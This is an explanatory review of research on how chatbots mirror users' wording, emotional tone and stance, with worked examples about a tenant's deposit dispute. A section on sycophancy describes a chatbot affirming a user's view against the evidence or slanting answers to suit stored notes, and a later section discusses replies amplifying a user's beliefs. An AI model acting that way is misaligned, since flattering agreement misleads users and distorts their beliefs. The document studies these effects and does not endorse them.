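# Linguistic accommodation in language models and its effects on users' views

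## What is linguistic accommodation, and what would it mean for a chatbot?

Linguistic accommodation is the way people adjust their speech or writing in response to whoever they are talking to. A doctor may say "heart attack" to a patient instead of "myocardial infarction", and old friends pick up each other's catchphrases. Chatbots do something that looks much the same. They run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their replies often reflect the user's wording and mood, and sometimes the user's opinions.

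Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot, "ugh, my landlord is such a snake, he kept £200 of my deposit for cleaning, that's theft right??", and the chatbot answers, "Ugh, what a snake. That's infuriating, and yes, it's theft." The reply repeats the tenant's wording ("ugh", "snake"). It also takes up the tenant's emotional register, the kind and intensity of feeling that a message expresses, which here is anger. And it adopts the tenant's stance, the position a speaker expresses on a question: keeping the money was theft. (Stance is not quite belief. The tenant may privately remember the state of the oven.)

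A chatbot can copy a user's wording without sharing their stance. "Ugh, sounds like a snake, but he can probably charge you if you left the place dirty" repeats the tenant's word but doesn't accept their view of the deduction. A chatbot can also agree in different words, as it would if it called the deduction theft in the flat prose of a solicitor's letter. Counting shared words therefore can't show whether a chatbot agrees with its users, however large the sample. Wording can still influence stance, though. In *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) describe opponents who refuse each other's terms, one side saying "fetus" and the other "unborn child", because whoever accepts the word is likely to take on its connotations too. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats "snake" has already partly accepted the tenant's judgement of the landlord.

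"Mirroring" is a useful general term for a model reflecting any of these layers because it doesn't imply a motive. Accommodation theory began with the motives of human speakers.

### Why people adjust to each other

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles and his collaborators were dissatisfied that sociolinguistics described how speech varies between settings without explaining why. They developed speech accommodation theory, which became communication accommodation theory as it expanded to cover gesture and dress. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) define its basic terms in *Communication Accommodation Theory*. Convergence is making one's behaviour more like the partner's, divergence is accentuating the differences, and maintenance is keeping one's own style whatever the partner does.

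Researchers first explained convergence as a way to win approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who wants to be liked talks more like the listener, provided the expected rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Few people set out to be disliked, so divergence needed another explanation. Giles attributed it to group identity, since speakers accentuate an accent or a dialect to mark themselves as members of a group they value. By 1982 researchers had added that a speaker may converge simply to be easier to follow. Divergence can also serve a practical purpose, as when a therapist says less so that the patient will say more.

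Research from that period found that in conversations between people of unequal status, the higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Both sides thought they were converging, but by objective measures their speech was moving apart, because the lower-status speakers were matching a stereotype of how important people talk instead of the person in front of them. Gallois and colleagues therefore distinguish linguistic accommodation, which is what happens in the speech, from psychological accommodation, which is what the speaker intends. For a chatbot, only linguistic accommodation can be measured straightforwardly.

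The theory also covers listeners, who judge both how much a speaker adjusts and why. In *Speech accommodation theory*, Giles, Mulac and colleagues describe work in a bilingual setting in which the more effort listeners saw in a speaker's convergence, the more favourably they rated the speaker and the more they converged in return. When an English Canadian switched to French, French Canadians responded more warmly if they thought he wanted to break down cultural barriers than if they thought the situation had forced him to switch.

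Listeners can also feel that a speaker accommodates too much or too little. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, define over-accommodation as adjustment that the listener perceives as going beyond the desired level, such as slow, simplified speech to someone who does not need it, and under-accommodation as adjustment that falls short. They cite an experiment in which people preferred social robots that over-accommodated to ones that under-accommodated, possibly because people see over-accommodation as a sign of effort. Over-accommodation depends on the listener's perception, whereas over-convergence is measured by comparison and means convergence stronger than that of people in a similar conversation. A chatbot could therefore over-converge without its user noticing.

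### Convergence without a motive

Pickering and Garrod (2004) offered a rival account that assumes much less about speakers' psychology. *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* argued that people in conversation come to share linguistic representations through a largely automatic process called interactive alignment. This process works through priming, in which hearing a phrase activates the listener's mental representations of its sounds, words, grammar and meaning. Speaking uses the same representations, which stay active for a while, so recently heard forms are the easiest to produce when the listener replies. Alignment at one level also strengthens alignment at others. Shared words encourage shared grammar, and both help the two people arrive at the same "situation model", their picture of who and what is under discussion.

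Some of the best evidence comes from grammatical choices that carry no social meaning, since people are unlikely to copy these to win approval. In an experiment that Pickering and Garrod describe, two people took turns describing pictures, and one of them was secretly working from a script. The other person tended to reuse the scripted construction for the next picture. After hearing that a cowboy was offering a banana "to the robber", they were more likely to use "to" themselves, and after hearing that he was offering "the robber the banana", they were more likely to leave it out. The effect was stronger when both descriptions used the same verb.

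People can align in this sense and still disagree completely. To argue over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain, two people must mean the same parties by those names. Garrod and Pickering (2004) make the same point about liars in *Why is conversation so easy?*, since liars also have to make themselves understood. But people's opinions sometimes align along with their words. Pickering and Garrod report a study of group discussions in which members of five-person groups tended to align with the previous speaker's opinion about what mattered most, while members of ten-person groups tended to align with the dominant speaker's.

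Priming does not easily explain convergence that depends on who the partner is. In *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?*, a commentary published alongside the original article, Krauss and Pardo (2004) describe how Bostonians gave fuller directions to a stranger who mentioned being from out of town or merely had an unfamiliar accent. They also cite a study of a talk-show host and his guests, in which high-status guests shifted their pitch less than low-status ones. The preceding words would not produce either pattern. Krauss and Pardo wanted a hybrid theory, but they disagree with Garrod and Pickering less than it seems, since Garrod and Pickering also accept that a speaker's goals can promote or inhibit alignment.

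Branigan and colleagues later sorted the candidate explanations by whether they depend on beliefs about the partner. Priming does not, but choosing words the partner will understand or like does. All three can operate in one conversation. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment that shows the role of belief. People reused a computer's words more often when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when the screen presented it as an advanced one, although the two systems behaved identically.

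This contrast matters for chatbots because nobody knows whether a language model has anything that could be called a social motive. Explaining its convergence as a wish for approval would assume that it does. Giles's account of the listener still applies, because the listener is a person, who may see warmth or effort in a reply whether or not there is any. Priming seems to fit the model's side better, but it is a theory about human minds, and similar output does not establish a similar mechanism. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared model replies with human ones in *Do language models accommodate their users?* and found patterns different enough that they suspected very different causes.

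The experimental logic does carry over. A researcher can give a model the same message twice, attributed once to a professor and once to a ten-year-old. If the replies converge equally, the words alone could explain the convergence. If they differ, the model is responding to who the user appears to be. The researcher can establish this without settling whether the model wants anything.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

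A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, each token being a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on its context, which is all the text it has been given, including the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any stored notes about the user. The software then picks a token and adds it to the text. In a typed conversation, the user's mood can therefore affect the reply only through what is in the context. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people who were accommodating each other. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable answers, so that the model responds to text instead of just continuing it. In training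 on human preferences, people compare alternative replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people choose. Any of these stages could strengthen or weaken mirroring.

### Sycophancy, personalisation and justified agreement

Several other things look like accommodation from the outside, and the tenant's case can separate them.

Sycophancy comes in two forms. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user. If the tenant admits that the flat was filthy on the last day and the chatbot still declares, in formal legal English, that the landlord is a thief, the reply is sycophantic even though it does not match the tenant's wording. The reply "Ugh, grim, but if it was filthy he can probably bill you" matches the tenant's style without being sycophantic. Perspective sycophancy, which is harder to spot, is framing an answer excessively from the user's own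 viewpoint, with or without openly endorsing it. For example, a reply might never use the word "theft" but still discuss the deduction only as something done to a tenant, without mentioning that the landlord may have had to pay a cleaner.

Personalisation uses facts about the user to change what the reply contains. If a stored note places the tenant in Glasgow and the chatbot explains the Scottish rules on deposits, it has personalised its answer, and it would do so however the tenant wrote. Giles and Gardikiotis define accommodation more broadly, to include any way a machine adapts to a person's characteristics and needs. They also distinguish covert personalisation, which the system carries out unannounced, from customisation, where users choose the settings themselves. This distinction is useful because a user who asked for blunt answers is unlikely to be misled by getting them. The broader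 definition is less helpful here because it would include a recipe app that remembers a nut allergy, which has nothing to do with language. In borderline cases, personalisation is also sycophancy, as when a chatbot slants its answer to suit a stored note that the tenant hates landlords.

A chatbot may also agree with a user because the evidence supports the user's view. Suppose the tenant supplies a check-out report, signed by both sides, which records that the flat was spotless. The chatbot should then agree with the tenant that there are no grounds for the deduction. Having the landlord ask the same question with the same report shows whether the answer depends on the evidence, in which case it stays the same, or on who is asking, in which case it changes. This test is weaker on questions of politics or taste, which have no equivalent of the signed report. A consistent answer to those questions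 shows that the chatbot's stance does not depend on the user, but it does not show that the stance is right.

Accommodation can help the user. Suppose the tenant is learning English and writes, "the man keep my house money, i not know the word." A good reply would use short sentences and explain the word "deposit," but it wouldn't copy the tenant's grammar, which would be insulting. This is accommodation with very little convergence. People routinely adjust their speech this way. Wu and Cai describe parents narrating a picture book, who said "the boy" instead of "he" more often the younger their child was, and adults who did the same for second-language learners. They also cite research showing that adults raise their pitch and sound affectionate with both babies and pets, but pronounce their vowels more distinctly only with babies. This suggests that the purpose of the distinct vowels is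 to help the listener understand, not to express affection, and plain words for a beginner serve the same purpose.

### From mirroring to changed beliefs

The worry that mirroring might distort what people think assumes that models mirror their users, that mirroring affects those users, and that the effects build up over a conversation. There is good evidence for the first claim at the level of wording. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT converged on its users far more than they converged on it. Claims that models also mirror users' register and stance need separate evidence.

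Drift is a change in the model's stance or the user's belief over a conversation, measured from where that party started. Amplification is the narrower case in which the model's replies make the user's belief more extreme or more certain. If a tenant starts a conversation thinking the deduction was a bit unfair and ends it certain that it was theft, the tenant's belief has drifted. A reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the chatbot's replies caused that change, so the transcript isn't enough to establish amplification.

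Accommodation could create a feedback loop between a user and a chatbot. Branigan and colleagues predicted one for vocabulary in 2010, when dialogue systems were far cruder. If a person says "couch" and the computer says it back, the word becomes more active in the person's mind, and they are more likely to use it again. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens with convictions. A chatbot might copy a user's slang and seem friendly without changing their views. It might also agree with a user who is already certain and so cannot become more convinced. And because people can talk themselves into a grievance unaided, researchers who want to know whether a chatbot made a user angrier have to compare that user with someone who spent the same amount of time with a different chatbot, or with none.

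## How closely do models and users match each other's wording?

Wording is the easiest aspect of mirroring to study because a computer can count words. Researchers mostly count function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, which people use largely without thought. A tenant complaining about a deposit will almost always use the words "landlord" and "deposit", but how often they write "I", "not" or "but" depends less on the subject. The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionary sorts words into classes such as personal pronouns and conjunctions.

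### Two ways to measure matching

The older measure is the style matching score. For a single class of words it is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a is the share of one speaker's words that belong to the class and b is the other speaker's share. If personal pronouns make up 10% of the tenant's words and 6% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Equal shares score 1, and the score is 0 when only one of the two uses the class at all. Researchers usually average the scores for eight or nine classes.

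Swapping a and b doesn't change the score, so it can't show who adapted to whom. It also can't show that anyone adapted, since two people with similar writing habits will match even if neither has read the other's writing.

Directional convergence compares speakers with their own habits instead. It is

P(reply has feature | previous turn has it) − P(reply has feature)

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's replies contain a negation such as "not" or "never", but 51% do when the user's message contained one. The chatbot's convergence on negations is then 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. If 20% of the user's messages contain a negation overall and 28% do after the chatbot has used one, the user's convergence is 0.08. Because each score is measured against that party's own usual rate, the researcher can see that the chatbot is adjusting to the user more than the user is adjusting to it. A score of zero would mean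 that the previous turn makes no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence.

Directional convergence is still a correlation. Anyone who answers "Why won't my printer work?" is likely to use a "not" or a "doesn't", so some of what looks like accommodation is just a normal result of answering a question. Researchers compare chatbots with people in similar conversations to find out how much.

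### Models in place of human speakers

Blevins and colleagues compared models with people directly by having models take over one side of existing human dialogues. They used 707 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. A model read the first five turns and wrote every second turn from the sixth onwards, while the other speaker's lines stayed the same. The researchers could then compare each line the model wrote with the human line it replaced. A random line from the same collection showed how much matching would arise by chance.

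The sixteen models tested were four sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, with each size in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Testing each model on three collections gave 48 comparisons per feature. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the model matched the previous turn significantly more than each baseline did.

| Feature | More than a random line | More than the human speaker |
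|---|---|---|
| Function words | 38% to 88%, depending on the class | 10% to 56%, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Reuse of words in general | 85% | 79% |
| Length | 81% | 63% |

The paper measures word reuse by "token novelty", the percentage of words in a reply that did not appear in the previous turn, so a lower figure means more convergence. The formula printed in the paper gives the percentage of repeated words instead, but the scores only make sense as percentages of new words. The length figures are the least trustworthy, because the researchers cut every reply off at 40 tokens and because, in the paper's tables, each of the sixteen models has exactly the same length scores for the radio interviews as for the film scripts, which looks like a copying error.

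Models usually respond to the wording in front of them, and they often over-converge. But these percentages measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. In the everyday conversations, 76% of the words in a human reply were new, compared with 79% in a random line. The figure was 66% to 69% for pretrained models and 70% to 76% for instruction-tuned ones. The human speakers were only slightly more responsive than chance, so models can easily exceed them.

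Over-convergence also depended on the setting. In the everyday conversations and the film scripts, instruction-tuned models repeated names far more than people did. In the radio interviews, where people often repeated each other's names, most models repeated names less than people did. Apart from names, the instruction-tuned models generally converged less than the pretrained ones.

Some of the over-convergence comes from the scoring. If neither speaker uses a quantifier, such as "some" or "many", their rates are equal, so the match counts as perfect. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the previous line contained one, and that alone raised its score. In one exchange, a customer buying flowers says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add some baby's breath, while the model asks whether the customer wants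 the flowers delivered. The model scores higher because its reply happens to contain no quantifier, like the customer's line.

Instruction-tuned Gemma models had the opposite problem. They used so many extra conjunctions that they seemed to ignore the other speaker. The largest model scored 0.49 on function words overall in the everyday conversations, slightly below the score for a randomly chosen line.

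Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first line with all five turns before it. Like the human speakers' lines, the models' lines mostly resembled their own character's earlier lines more than the other character's. A model that simply copied from its context would not show this difference.

Measures of shared grammar depend heavily on the size of the reply. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, broke each sentence of the same models' replies to the everyday conversations into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase consisting of an article and a noun. Every instruction-tuned model reused more of the previous turn's rules than the human speaker had. But a reply with more rules has more chances to overlap with any text, and the instruction-tuned models' replies overlapped more even with unrelated lines from other conversations.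 Before any adjustment for size, the odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a given rule were 56% higher than for a pretrained model. With the number of rules in the reply held constant, the odds were 40% lower, and the instruction-tuned models no longer reused more rules than the human speakers.

All sixteen models' wording overlapped more with the real previous turn than with an unrelated one. Some of the extra overlap may be due to a shared topic, which Eberstadt's comparison could not rule out.

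### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Because people don't usually ask a chatbot to finish a film script, Blevins measured directional convergence for both users and models in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The sample had 5,000 conversations in each of five languages and about 2,500 to 4,800 in three others, all with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. For comparison, Blevins again used DailyDialog, and added a collection of chats in which people helped each other with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

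Besides function words, the study measured convergence on the 100 most common nouns in each collection. Where a suitable dictionary existed, Blevins kept only nouns with at least one synonym, so that using the same noun as the other party would reflect a choice. These are the English results:

| Who is converging | Function words | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
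| Users towards ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in everyday conversations | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as much as they matched its own, and their nouns about three times as much. It also matched its users' wording more than any human group matched their partners'. Users matched ChatGPT's wording about as much as people match each other's, except that they picked up its negations more.

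The result for nouns is the most dramatic but probably the least interesting. The list of common nouns includes "code", "error" and "function". When someone asks for help with an error in their code, a useful answer will almost certainly contain "error" and "code", and synonyms would only be confusing. Most nouns on the list reveal little about the speaker, unlike the choice between "fetus" and "unborn child".

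In the Ubuntu chats, people who gave help converged almost exactly as much as people who asked for it, which suggests that the difference between asking and answering does not fully explain the gap. But Ubuntu helpers write briefly. Exchanges in those chats average about 40 tokens, compared with more than 400 in the English ChatGPT logs. A long answer has far more room for the user's nouns, and no human group in the comparison wrote at nearly that length.

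The formula itself could also exaggerate the gap. It subtracts a speaker's usual rate of using a feature, which includes their replies to messages that had the feature. The more common the feature is in the messages they reply to, the lower they score for the same responsiveness. Suppose that 70% of ChatGPT's long messages contain a negation but only 30% of users' short ones do, and that each party is 30 percentage points more likely to use a negation when replying to a message that contains one. ChatGPT would then score 0.21 and the users 0.09, even though the two are equally responsive. These scores are close to what Blevins found.

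Invented percentages aren't a good reason to dismiss the real gap, and the gap for nouns is harder to explain this way because any single noun is fairly rare in both parties' messages. But we can't tell from the function-word scores alone how much more responsive ChatGPT is.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, analysed 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, each at least five exchanges long. They measured how similar each message was to the one just before it in its rates of ten kinds of function word, then subtracted its similarity to a random message from another conversation. On average, GPT-4o's messages were .068 more similar to their own user's messages than to another user's, while users' messages were .037 more similar to GPT-4o's messages in their own conversation than to those in another. (The first figure matches Blevins's .068 only by coincidence,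 since the scales differ.) The model's figure is again nearly double the users', and this method doesn't use the formula that might have inflated the model's earlier figure.

### Why chatbots can adapt and still sound different

Chatbots look much less accommodating on the style matching score. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) reports the score for 29,037 English conversations from WildChat and 23,411 from LMSYS, a similar collection that covers 25 models. The averages ran from 63% for one Llama model to 72% for Claude 2, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at about 68%. According to guidance for LIWC, conversations between people generally score 83% to 94%.

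Blevins's finding that ChatGPT over-converges also comes from WildChat. The two results are compatible because style matching measures how alike two parties are, while convergence measures how much one responds to the other. Suppose personal pronouns make up 15% of an upset tenant's words, and the chatbot raises its own share from its usual 4% to 6%. The chatbot has moved towards the tenant, but the style matching score is only 0.57. A chatbot with a strong style of its own can therefore adjust readily to a user and still sound very different from them.

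The human range is also an unreliable benchmark. In the everyday conversations that Blevins and colleagues used, the human speakers scored only 0.54. Those scores came from single short turns, whereas Durandard and colleagues pooled each party's words over a whole conversation. The score varies so much with the kind and amount of text that it is useful only for comparing texts within one collection.

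*LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) compared models' and people's answers to questions. The models' answers were closer to the question in meaning, while the people's were closer in style. This fits the noun result, since a model that stays on the subject will repeat the subject's vocabulary.

Developers could make models match users' style more closely. When Durandard and colleagues explained the style matching score to a small Llama 3 model and told it to maximise the score, its scores rose by about 7%. When they directly adjusted the model's word probabilities to favour the kinds of function word it was underusing, its scores rose by about 13%.

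### Whether matching builds up

Blevins found no consistent tendency for users' and ChatGPT's wording to grow more alike as a conversation went on, which would be expected if each kept adjusting to the other. Blevins fitted a trend line to each party's convergence scores in each language, separately for function words and nouns. Only 10 of the 32 lines had a significant slope, and some of those slopes were positive and others negative. On function words, users and ChatGPT converged on each other more as conversations continued in Russian, but less in Portuguese.

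Chen and colleagues found a clearer pattern. GPT-4o adjusted most in its first reply, with an extra similarity to its own user of .171, and then stayed at about .068 for the next ten replies. The users' extra similarity started lower and rose by about .004 per turn. This increase came entirely from two groups of words, those related to "you" and those related to "I". Over nine turns it was small for both, at 0.22 of a standard deviation for "you" words and 0.14 for "I" words.

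The two studies can both be right. Blevins measured how strongly each reply responds to the turn before it, and Chen and colleagues measured how similar the two parties had become. A user who responds equally strongly at every turn will still grow more like the chatbot if some of each adjustment lasts. This growing similarity is also confined to a few pronouns in long English conversations, so an average over nine word classes could easily hide it.

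Those users may not have been adapting to the chatbot at all. They used "I" less as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o because it seldom uses the word. But Chen and colleagues found that people talking to strangers on the telephone also say "I" less as a call continues. Users may have talked about themselves less once they had explained what they wanted, and moved towards the chatbot's style by accident. The increase in similarity was strongest in a mixed group of conversations that included casual chat, role-play and translation, and absent from conversations about coding. Users became more similar to the chatbot over time in only 50.2% of conversations.

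The results for grammar are somewhat different. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had copies of GPT-4o talk to each other about what makes a day a good day. They wrote 17 sets of instructions for different ways of speaking and paired each set with all the others. They took the grammatical rules that one copy used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether its partner had used them in the first half. As a control, they also checked the first halves of unrelated conversations. The odds of finding a rule were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in an unrelated one. In telephone calls between people, they were about 26% higher.

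To see when this happened, Kandra and colleagues ran one pair of GPT-4o copies through 506 usable conversations. The two grew more alike throughout, and fastest near the beginning. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can adapt gradually without instructions. But both parties were models, each adjusting to the other, so the result isn't evidence that users and chatbots drift together.

Both teams studied telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, but their different methods led to very different results. Kandra and colleagues found that people adopted each other's grammar between the first and second halves of a call. Chen and colleagues found that adjacent turns were less alike than turns from unrelated calls, in both function words and grammar. A likely reason is that when one person tells a story, the other says "uh-huh", so their adjacent turns differ even if each later borrows the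 other's constructions.

Other studies disagree about the trend as well. Durandard and colleagues found that style matching in WildChat dropped from the first exchange to the second, then stayed level, which fits the early peak in GPT-4o's adjustment. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), an analysis of 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, reports that convergence with ChatGPT keeps declining. It also found that hedging and softening were associated with more accommodation in conversations between people, but with less when the AI hedged or softened.

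Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, report instead that matching increases as conversations get longer. They found convergence over time in 58 of 98 kinds of word. But they counted a kind of word as converging if its trend was stronger than the average trend, and roughly half would pass that test whether the average trend was rising or falling. On balance, the evidence is much better for a large early adjustment by the model than for a steady build-up on either side.

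### Whether users take on a chatbot's style

Wu and Cai report that in older studies, people aligned more with a partner they believed to be a computer, whether they were typing or speaking. They apparently assumed that a computer had limited language and needed help. Few people think that of a current chatbot, so the extra alignment should shrink. As this account predicts, Blevins found that ChatGPT users aligned at rates close to those between people. Wu and Cai also cite a recent experiment with spoken conversation in which people aligned their grammar less with the same partner when they believed it was artificial.

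Blevins suggests that once a system writes fluently enough to keep a conversation going, people's ordinary and largely unconscious habits of accommodation may take over. In an earlier study, from 2021, people accommodated bots differently than they did other people, but those bots often gave incoherent replies.

People can write more bluntly to a chatbot than to a person and still match the wording of each message just as much. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer-service conversations in which users' opening messages to an AI assistant were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent than their opening messages to a human agent. A measure that compares users with their own usual rate in those conversations would miss bluntness that lasts the whole conversation, because it is already part of that rate.

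Researchers can't tell from logs whether a chatbot's style affected the user, because the chatbot is adapting to the user at the same time. An experiment avoids this problem by fixing the chatbot's style in advance. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine arriving in an unfamiliar capital without their phone or documents and to find their embassy on a map. They randomly assigned each person a ChatGPT-based assistant that gave directions in either a warm, encouraging style or a brief, businesslike one. The route was the same in both versions.

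If users absorb a chatbot's style, the two groups should have ended up writing differently. Derner and colleagues found little overall difference, only some alignment on particular features. This is the most direct test of whether users adopt a chatbot's style, but it was short. People looking for a street have little reason to write at length, and a few lines of directions give them little chance to pick up the chatbot's style.

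### Differences between languages and countries

ChatGPT converged on its users' wording more than they converged on its wording in all eight languages that Blevins studied: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. It converged roughly two to three times as much as users did on function words, and three to four times as much on nouns. Differences between the languages are harder to interpret. Italian has the highest function-word score, .135, but the Italian dictionary covers only five of the nine word classes, and one of them, quantifiers, raises the average. The comparisons with human conversations were all in English, so the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT converged more than a person would have in the other seven languages.

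*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a much larger study, covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77% converged in meaning, but about 57% diverged in language. Where there was accommodation, the AI led it. Blevins found positive convergence on both sides in Chinese. The two findings may be compatible, because a chatbot can respond to the wording of each message while the two sides' styles diverge over the whole conversation, for instance if the user's messages get shorter and the chatbot's don't. The combination of shared meaning and separate styles resembles what Durandard and colleagues found in answers to questions.

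Chang and Wang looked for cultural differences in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They grouped users by their birth country's scores on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Users from more hierarchical countries and the models they talked to matched each other more closely on words of obligation, such as "must" and "need". No other cultural dimension had a significant effect on overall matching.

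The study used a Granger causality test to see who was following whom. The test checks whether one party's past word use helps predict the other's next message. Depending on the cultural group, users' wording predicted the models' for 47% to 81% of the kinds of word tested, while the models' wording predicted the users' for 18% to 46%. In every group, the models followed the users more often than the users followed the models, which agrees with the results from ChatGPT logs.

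The evidence for differences between cultures is weaker. The models adapted on 81% of word types for users from the most "indulgent" countries (those that restrain enjoyment of life the least) and on 52% for users from the least indulgent. Users from the most indulgent countries also adapted more to the models, at 46% against 19%. But these percentages count statistically significant results, and a larger group of users will produce more significant results even if its behaviour is the same. The conversations also average only three to four exchanges, so the test has very little earlier conversation to analyse.

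### Which models these results describe

The models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. The ChatGPT logs cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the experiments with human dialogues used Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and the remaining collections include systems as old as Claude 2. Chatbots in use at the end of 2026 are several generations newer, so the exact figures may well have changed.

So far, models have fairly consistently matched their users' wording more than users have matched theirs. GPT-4o and its predecessors each converged on function words about twice as much as their users did, although GPT-4o was measured with a different method. Model size doesn't seem to matter greatly. In tests by Blevins and colleagues, larger models converged slightly less, but the difference wasn't significant, and Durandard and colleagues found no reliable difference between small and large models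 in real conversations. Training may matter more than size, since instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of the same model behaved differently on nearly every measure. Changing how a chatbot is trained could therefore change how much it mirrors its users' wording.

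## Do models match their users' emotional register?

Suppose the tenant writes, "he's just taken ANOTHER £100, for the garden, I'm so angry I'm shaking." A chatbot could copy the anger: "Another £100, for a garden? That's infuriating." It could respond with a different emotion that suits the situation: "That's a horrible thing to get on top of everything else. Let's see whether your contract mentions the garden." Or it could intensify the anger: "He's robbing you, and he'll keep doing it until someone makes him stop."

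The three replies would probably leave the tenant in very different moods, even though they all depend on the tenant's anger and could easily be lumped together as "emotional mirroring".

*Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020), a qualitative study of users' expectations, found that people like a chatbot to echo their happiness but prefer attention and support when they feel bad. Human therapists also seem to match their patients only some of the time. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) describes one study in which patients were less distressed after treatment if their therapist's style had matched theirs more closely, and another in which therapists often slowed down when their patients sped up.

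### How researchers measure emotional matching

One method scores each turn for valence, which is how negative or positive it sounds. In the co-writing studies described below, researchers use a language model to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same for a set of negative words and a set of positive words, then score the passage by its position along the line from the negative set to the positive set.

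They then correlate each turn's score with the next turn's score, separately for the model's replies to the user and the user's replies to the model.

A correlation can't separate copying from the other two behaviours. Suppose three of the tenant's messages score −0.6, −0.3 and 0. Replies with the same scores would correlate perfectly with them, but so would calmer replies scoring −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and angrier ones scoring −0.9, −0.45 and 0. The slope is more informative because it measures how much the reply's score changes for each one-point change in the user's. Here it would be 1 for the copied replies, a third for the calmer ones and 1.5 for the angrier ones. However, random errors in scoring the user's messages pull the slope towards zero.

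Valence also puts anger and grief at the same end of the scale, so a mournful reply to a furious message can look like a match. To tell them apart, researchers use a classifier that estimates how much of each emotion a text expresses, and compare the user's mixture, P, with the model's, Q. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two mixtures, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far each one differs from that average. The result is 0 if the mixtures are identical and, in the usual units, 1 if they have no emotion in common. A purely sympathetic reply to a purely angry message would score 1, even if the user welcomed it.

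### Who sets the tone when people and models write together

Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, had people write short stories with a model, taking turns of about 25 to 30 words. They analysed 87 stories of ten exchanges each. For each one-point rise in the valence of a person's turn, the valence of the model's next turn rose by 0.232. When the model's valence rose by one point, the person's next turn rose by only 0.091. The model's tone moved in the same direction as the person's on 58.9% of turns, while people's tone moved in the same direction as the model's on 49.2%, about chance.

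The models followed people more than people followed the models, but the models' slope of 0.232 is far below what copying would produce. The models were slightly more positive, averaging 0.004 compared with −0.089 for people.

Each participant wrote with one of four models:

| Model | Average correlation with the person's previous turn | Model's average valence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.301 | 0.085 |
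| Llama 3.3 | 0.255 | −0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.198 | −0.219 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.180 | 0.154 |

The differences in correlation were not significant, but with only 18 to 26 stories per model, the study could easily have missed real ones. Claude wrote darker passages than the average person in the study, so not all models default to a cheerful tone. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) also found differences between models. Its model-written chats were more positive than human ones overall, but those by OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less positive than the other models' chats, and o3's were closest to the human ones.

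People might also follow each other's tone, so the figures need a human comparison. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) added 36 stories written by pairs of people and 80 written by pairs of models to a slightly larger set of the mixed stories. Partners followed each other's tone in all three groups, and in the mixed stories the model again adapted more than the person did. But the average imbalance between partners, ignoring which of them adapted more, was not reliably larger in the mixed stories (0.61) than between people (0.52) or between models (0.50). Each correlation uses at most ten pairs of turns, so chance alone would produce an imbalance of about 0.45. The study therefore can't establish that models over-converge on emotional tone.

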